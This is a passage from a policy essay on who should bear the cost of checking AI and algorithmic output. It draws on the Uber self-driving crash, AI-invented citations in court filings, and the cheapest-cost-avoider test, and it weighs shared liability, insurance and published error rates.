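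The case ended much as Elish's theory would predict. A prosecutor decided that Uber was not criminally liable (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Vasquez, charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation (Reuters, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023).

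Vasquez was partly to blame, though. IoT World Today's *Uber Driver Pleads Guilty in Self-Driving Crash* reports that she was on her phone and that federal investigators named her inattention as the main cause. Her lawyers answered that Uber had put only one employee in the car and had switched off its emergency braking. Both points seem right. She should have watched the road, but it was predictable from Bainbridge's work that someone alone in a car that nearly always drives itself would stop watching.

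Elish doesn't think every automated system creates a crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the plaintiffs and the press blamed the machine and its manufacturer. The operators couldn't see the malfunction, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the accidents became public. This suggests that people are most likely to be blamed when they appear to have had a chance to step in. A notice to check the output makes users appear to have had that chance, even when they couldn't have found the error.

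### When human oversight excuses a bad system

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He argues that this leaves errors uncorrected and also leads agencies to adopt tools they should have rejected, because promising human review makes a faulty system look acceptable. When something goes wrong, the blame then falls on the employee who used the system rather than on the officials who chose it and the vendor who sold it.

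In January 2020, for example, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after facial recognition software falsely matched his driving licence photo to a thief on a security video. The police chief later blamed a bad investigation, not the software. The investigation was bad, but officers had started it from a false match. In 2024 the city paid Williams $300,000 and agreed not to arrest people based on a match alone, so the deployer eventually bore part of the burden.

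Green's evidence that people oversee algorithms badly is stronger than his evidence that oversight policies legitimise those algorithms. Nobody has counted how many systems agencies would have rejected if they could not have promised human review.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that lawmakers often add a person to an automated system without deciding what her role is. They identify nine possible roles. She might correct errors, take over when the system breaks down, give reasons for a decision, or treat the people it affects with dignity. She might also slow the process, connect the system with its users, or keep a human in employment. Sometimes she is there only to show that somebody did something, or to be accountable if things go wrong.

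A person can be good at one role and useless at another. For example, a clerk who signs every decision slows the process down but may not correct any errors. Crootof and colleagues accept that someone can legitimately be responsible for a decision if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make it. A lawyer with a week to file a brief usually has all four. The tenant has the power to decide when to send her notice and enough time to do so, but she lacks the information.

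Blaming the wrong person can also leave the fault uncorrected. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with another ship, killing ten sailors, after its crew lost track of which station controlled the steering. The display showing this used very small type. Crootof and colleagues report that the US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system. The Navy later decided, though, to replace the touchscreen controls with physical ones after surveying its crews.

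### The case for leaving the duty with users

The same article contains evidence that human checks can be worthwhile. Michigan used a system called MIDAS to detect fraud in unemployment claims. An audit found that 93% of its fully automatic fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of the findings that a person had reviewed. Many people would have been better off with a reviewer, although 44% is still a terrible error rate and the cases may have differed in other ways.

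The duty to check is not new for professionals. A senior lawyer has always answered for a junior's research, and her clients pay her partly for her judgment. If she replaces the junior with a chatbot, she still bears the risk of a bad citation. Shifting that risk to the developer would give her a protection she never had with the junior.

Users also know what they want an answer for, which the developer of a general chatbot can't know in advance. If developers had to assume the riskiest use, they would burden everyone with precautions that most people don't need.

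Full developer liability could also make users less careful. Suppose the chatbot gives the tenant a wrong notice period 5% of the time, an error costs £1,200, and a £3 check catches 95% of errors. Checking reduces the expected cost from £60 to £6, which is £3 for the check plus £3 for the errors it misses. If the developer had to repay every loss in full, the tenant would save £3 by not checking, but their combined expected cost would go back up to £60. The developer would have to recover that money through its prices or stop the chatbot from answering tenancy questions.

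A refusal would hurt people who can't afford anything better. Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* reports that the World Justice Project ranked the United States 112th of 143 countries for accessible and affordable civil justice in 2025. It also reports that some plaintiffs and small firms have won cases with AI's help, including a retaliation suit that ended in a $27.5 million verdict.

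The incentive argument also counts against making users bear every loss, however, because developers would then have less reason to prevent errors. A developer with no liability still has to compete for customers, but customers can reward accuracy only if they can observe it. Users who can claim compensation also usually still have reasons to be careful. The tenant would have to argue with her landlord, prove her claim, and perhaps wait months for the money.

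### Who can avoid the error most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi's test for such problems, from *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), places the loss on the cheapest cost avoider, the party who could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test in 1972 by asking who is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the comparison. That party needs to know how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. Who can best absorb the loss is a separate question, which matters when nobody could have prevented the error at low cost.

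| | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the error rate? | On average, from large tests | For its own task, if it keeps records | Rarely |
| Knows the stakes? | Rarely | In general terms | Usually |
| Can prevent the error cheaply? | Yes, if many users meet the same error | Yes, if its documents or settings cause it | Yes, if she can look up the answer or already knows the missing fact |
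| Can absorb the loss? | Usually, by spreading it over its customers | Often, with insurance | Often not |

Suppose 500 tenants ask a letting agency's chatbot about notice after the law changes, and it gives them all the outdated answer, "four weeks". Replacing the old text would cost the agency £200 in staff time. If every tenant looks up the rule instead, at £3 each, they spend £1,500 in total, and about 25 still miss the error. If those 25 lose £1,200 each, the total cost rises to £31,500. The agency is therefore the cheapest cost avoider for this error. But each tenant already knows whether they have agreed on shorter notice with their landlord, which the agency would have to spend a lot to find out.

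The lawyer easily passes the test when a citation is invented. She can look up the case in a minute, and she has to read it anyway if she wants to argue from it. A company that sells legal research tools could do even better by having software look up every citation before she sees it. She would still be responsible for checking, because she can't tell whether the software missed one. Someone without a lawyer can also confirm in a free database that a case exists, but they may not be able to tell whether it supports their argument.

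Who is best placed to catch a medical AI system's error depends on the error. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a system that assumes the patient could have a blood transfusion when it estimates the risk of a treatment. A physician who knows that her patient is a Jehovah's Witness can easily correct for that. But suppose a system is slightly biased toward diagnosing indigestion in older women who are having heart attacks. Each suggestion looks plausible, and one physician sees too few such patients to notice the pattern. The developer could find it by testing the system on thousands of cases, and the hospital could find it by comparing suggestions with later diagnoses. Holding the physician alone responsible would do little to prevent the next error.

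Copied code is the clearest case of a duty to check that falls on the wrong person. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) found that the terms of GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, require users to ensure that its suggestions don't infringe anyone's rights. A programmer can't tell from the output whose work it copies. GitHub, however, hosts many of the projects that the code could have come from, and has offered a filter that detects matches with public code. The programmer's employer can also run licence-scanning software over all its staff's code. The programmer is the cheapest cost avoider only if she invited the copying, for example by asking for another product's code. Copyright indemnities move some of this risk back to the vendor, but mainly for paying customers.

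### Who gets caught

The best evidence on who bears the burden comes from courts, because judges publish their decisions. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, October 2025) analysed 114 American cases from Charlotin's database in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that AI had caused or probably caused. Of the 129 firms and public offices involved, 50.4% were solo practices and 39.5% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%.

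These figures don't show that small firms are more careless. Pfefferkorn gives no comparison with the profession as a whole, and most American law firms are small. In a 2005 American Bar Foundation count, about half of all lawyers in private practice worked alone, close to the share in her sample. Large firms may also catch more errors before anyone outside sees them.

The figures do show that most of the lawyers who get caught have few colleagues to help them check. Pfefferkorn points out that busy caseloads, illness and caring for relatives take up their time, and that AI tools promise relief from those pressures. Five lawyers have less excuse because they appeared in more than one case, one of them in four cases within 30 days.

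People without lawyers account for more cases of AI errors in court filings than lawyers do. Pfefferkorn set aside 160 American cases in which such people had filed the errors. The proportion of cases from people without lawyers has barely changed since. UNC Law Library put it at about 60% in June 2026, and Vaquill found in October that 39% of American entries (587 of 1,492) named a lawyer. In Britain, too, such errors come mostly from people who represent themselves, often in employment tribunals, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026).

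These people often have no standard to compare an answer with. Stein, in *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an opinion essay written with the help of chatbots, distinguishes two difficulties. A user may not know what a good answer looks like, or she may not realise that anything has gone wrong and so have no reason to start checking. Warnings could help with the second difficulty but not the first.

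### Costs to judges, opponents and colleagues

An unchecked error also harms people who never used the AI system. Opposing lawyers spend hours looking for cases that don't exist, and their clients pay for those hours. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) describes a Texas brief in which the only real case was one the other side had already cited. The judge complained that her court, one of the busiest in the country, had few resources to spare for finding false citations. Invented opinions may also damage the reputations of the judges named as their authors, a concern quoted in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

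Courts can make the person who caused these costs pay some of them. Bloomberg Law reports that in one Illinois case, a firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that found the false citations. This works less well if the person at fault has no money. In British employment tribunals, each side normally pays its own costs, so an employer who spends £2,000 disproving invented cases will often not get it back, and taxpayers cover the judges' time.

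AI may also be increasing the number of lawsuits. Researchers at MIT and the University of Southern California examined 4.5 million federal civil suits and found that the number filed without a lawyer had nearly doubled since ChatGPT became popular, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports that a detection program found AI-written text in 0.1% of sampled complaints from 2019 to 2022, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. The sample had only 200 complaints per year, so the 18% could easily be off by five points even if the program classified every complaint correctly.

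The rise in lawsuits filed without a lawyer may have other causes. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts says that nobody has shown that these plaintiffs would not have sued without AI, and that consumer debt and defaults rose over the same period. Unchecked errors also don't account for all of the extra work. Even an accurate complaint takes a judge time to read and an opponent time to answer, and some of these plaintiffs have good claims that they could not have brought before.

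Office workers bear a similar burden. In a 2025 survey by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab, 40% of 1,150 American employees said that in the past month they had received AI-made work that looked finished but lacked substance. They estimated that each instance took nearly two hours to deal with. Such estimates are rough, and respondents may have blamed AI for bad work done without it.

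Records of programmers' work are better evidence. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied open-source software projects before and after the arrival of GitHub Copilot. Productivity rose, mainly among less experienced contributors, but their code needed more rework. The experienced programmers who maintain the projects reviewed 6.5% more code, and their own original output fell by 19%. AI can therefore save time for some people while leaving others to correct its output.

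### Shifted risk and new risk

Someone who pays for an error may be bearing a risk that another party used to bear, or a new one. Suppose 1,000 tenants need to know their notice period. Before chatbots, 300 of them asked a professional adviser, who was wrong 2% of the time and paid for the mistakes. The other 700 asked friends, who were wrong 20% of the time and paid nothing. Now all 1,000 ask a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time and whose developer pays nothing.

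| Whom the tenants used to ask | Tenants | Errors they paid for before | Errors they pay for now |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adviser | 300 | 0 | 15 |
| A friend | 700 | 140 | 35 |

The 300 former clients now pay for 15 errors. Advisers used to make six errors and pay for them, so that part of the risk has shifted to the tenants. The other nine errors occur because the chatbot is less accurate than an adviser, though the tenants also save the adviser's fee. The 700 who used to ask friends have 105 fewer errors to pay for. In this example, the chatbot shifts risk onto some individuals but greatly reduces the total number of errors that individuals pay for.

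The time that opposing lawyers spend on invented cases is mostly a new burden, since textbooks and junior lawyers seldom invented cases. Lawyers were already liable for their own bad citations, so that burden is neither new nor shifted. Lawsuits are harder to classify because, as *The New Pro Se* (2026) suggests, generative AI may affect whether someone with a grievance sues. If she would otherwise have done nothing, the whole burden of the case is new, and so is anything she wins.

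### Ways to share the burden

Shared liability would best fit the cheapest-cost-avoider test. The developer or deployer would pay for errors that a user couldn't reasonably have found, and a court would reduce the compensation of a user who had skipped a quick check. Users would still have a reason to check, and companies would have a reason to prevent errors. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) supports sharing liability because an output depends both on the user's request and on a model that the company alone determines. How a company advertises should matter too. As Blanchard and colleagues observe, promoting a tool as reliable or already vetted encourages people to treat its output as checked.

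The main difficulty with shared liability is the cost of applying it. A trial over how carefully a tenant read a chatbot's answer could easily cost more than the £1,200 at stake. Judges who already know the right answer may also overestimate how easy it was to find. Fixed payments for defined errors, like those European airlines owe passengers for long delays, would be cheaper to administer but less exact.

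Insurance can spread a loss that one person couldn't bear, and higher premiums for careless companies would give them a reason to improve. Many lawyers and physicians already have liability cover. The tenant benefits from insurance only if the insured party owes her money. AI errors are also hard to insure because many can happen at once. If one solicitor forgets a new rule, a few clients suffer, but a popular model that still gives the old rule can mislead thousands of people in the same month. In 2025 some insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover losses from faulty chatbots, while others, including the American insurer W. R. Berkley, moved to exclude AI from ordinary policies.

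Published error rates would help people decide what to check if they were specific to a topic, unlike benchmark averages. A tenant who knew that 8% of answers about notice periods were wrong would have reason to look up the rule. Deployers are best placed to produce such figures because they see the questions people ask. They could also collect corrections from users. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) recommends reminding people that they can give feedback. If the first of the 500 tenants to notice the old rule reported it, the agency could correct the answer for the rest.

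Green would go further for government systems. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would review both before the agency could adopt the system. This puts the burden of proof on the organisation that chooses the tool. The process would also be slow, and could delay systems that are better than the officials they assist.

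None of these measures helps a reviewer who has no time to review. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green as saying that human overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. A Washington state law described in Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* will require a physician to review certain algorithmic decisions, but this protects patients only if the physician has time to read the file.

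An organisation that pays for checking time also finds out how much checking costs. If the letting agency's chatbot answers 200 questions a day and each answer takes three minutes to check, the agency needs ten hours of staff time a day. One employee cannot provide that, even without the breaks that Bainbridge's half-hour limit implies. If the agency has to pay for those hours, it has a strong reason to see whether updating its documents would be cheaper, but it has no such reason if it leaves the checking to its tenants.
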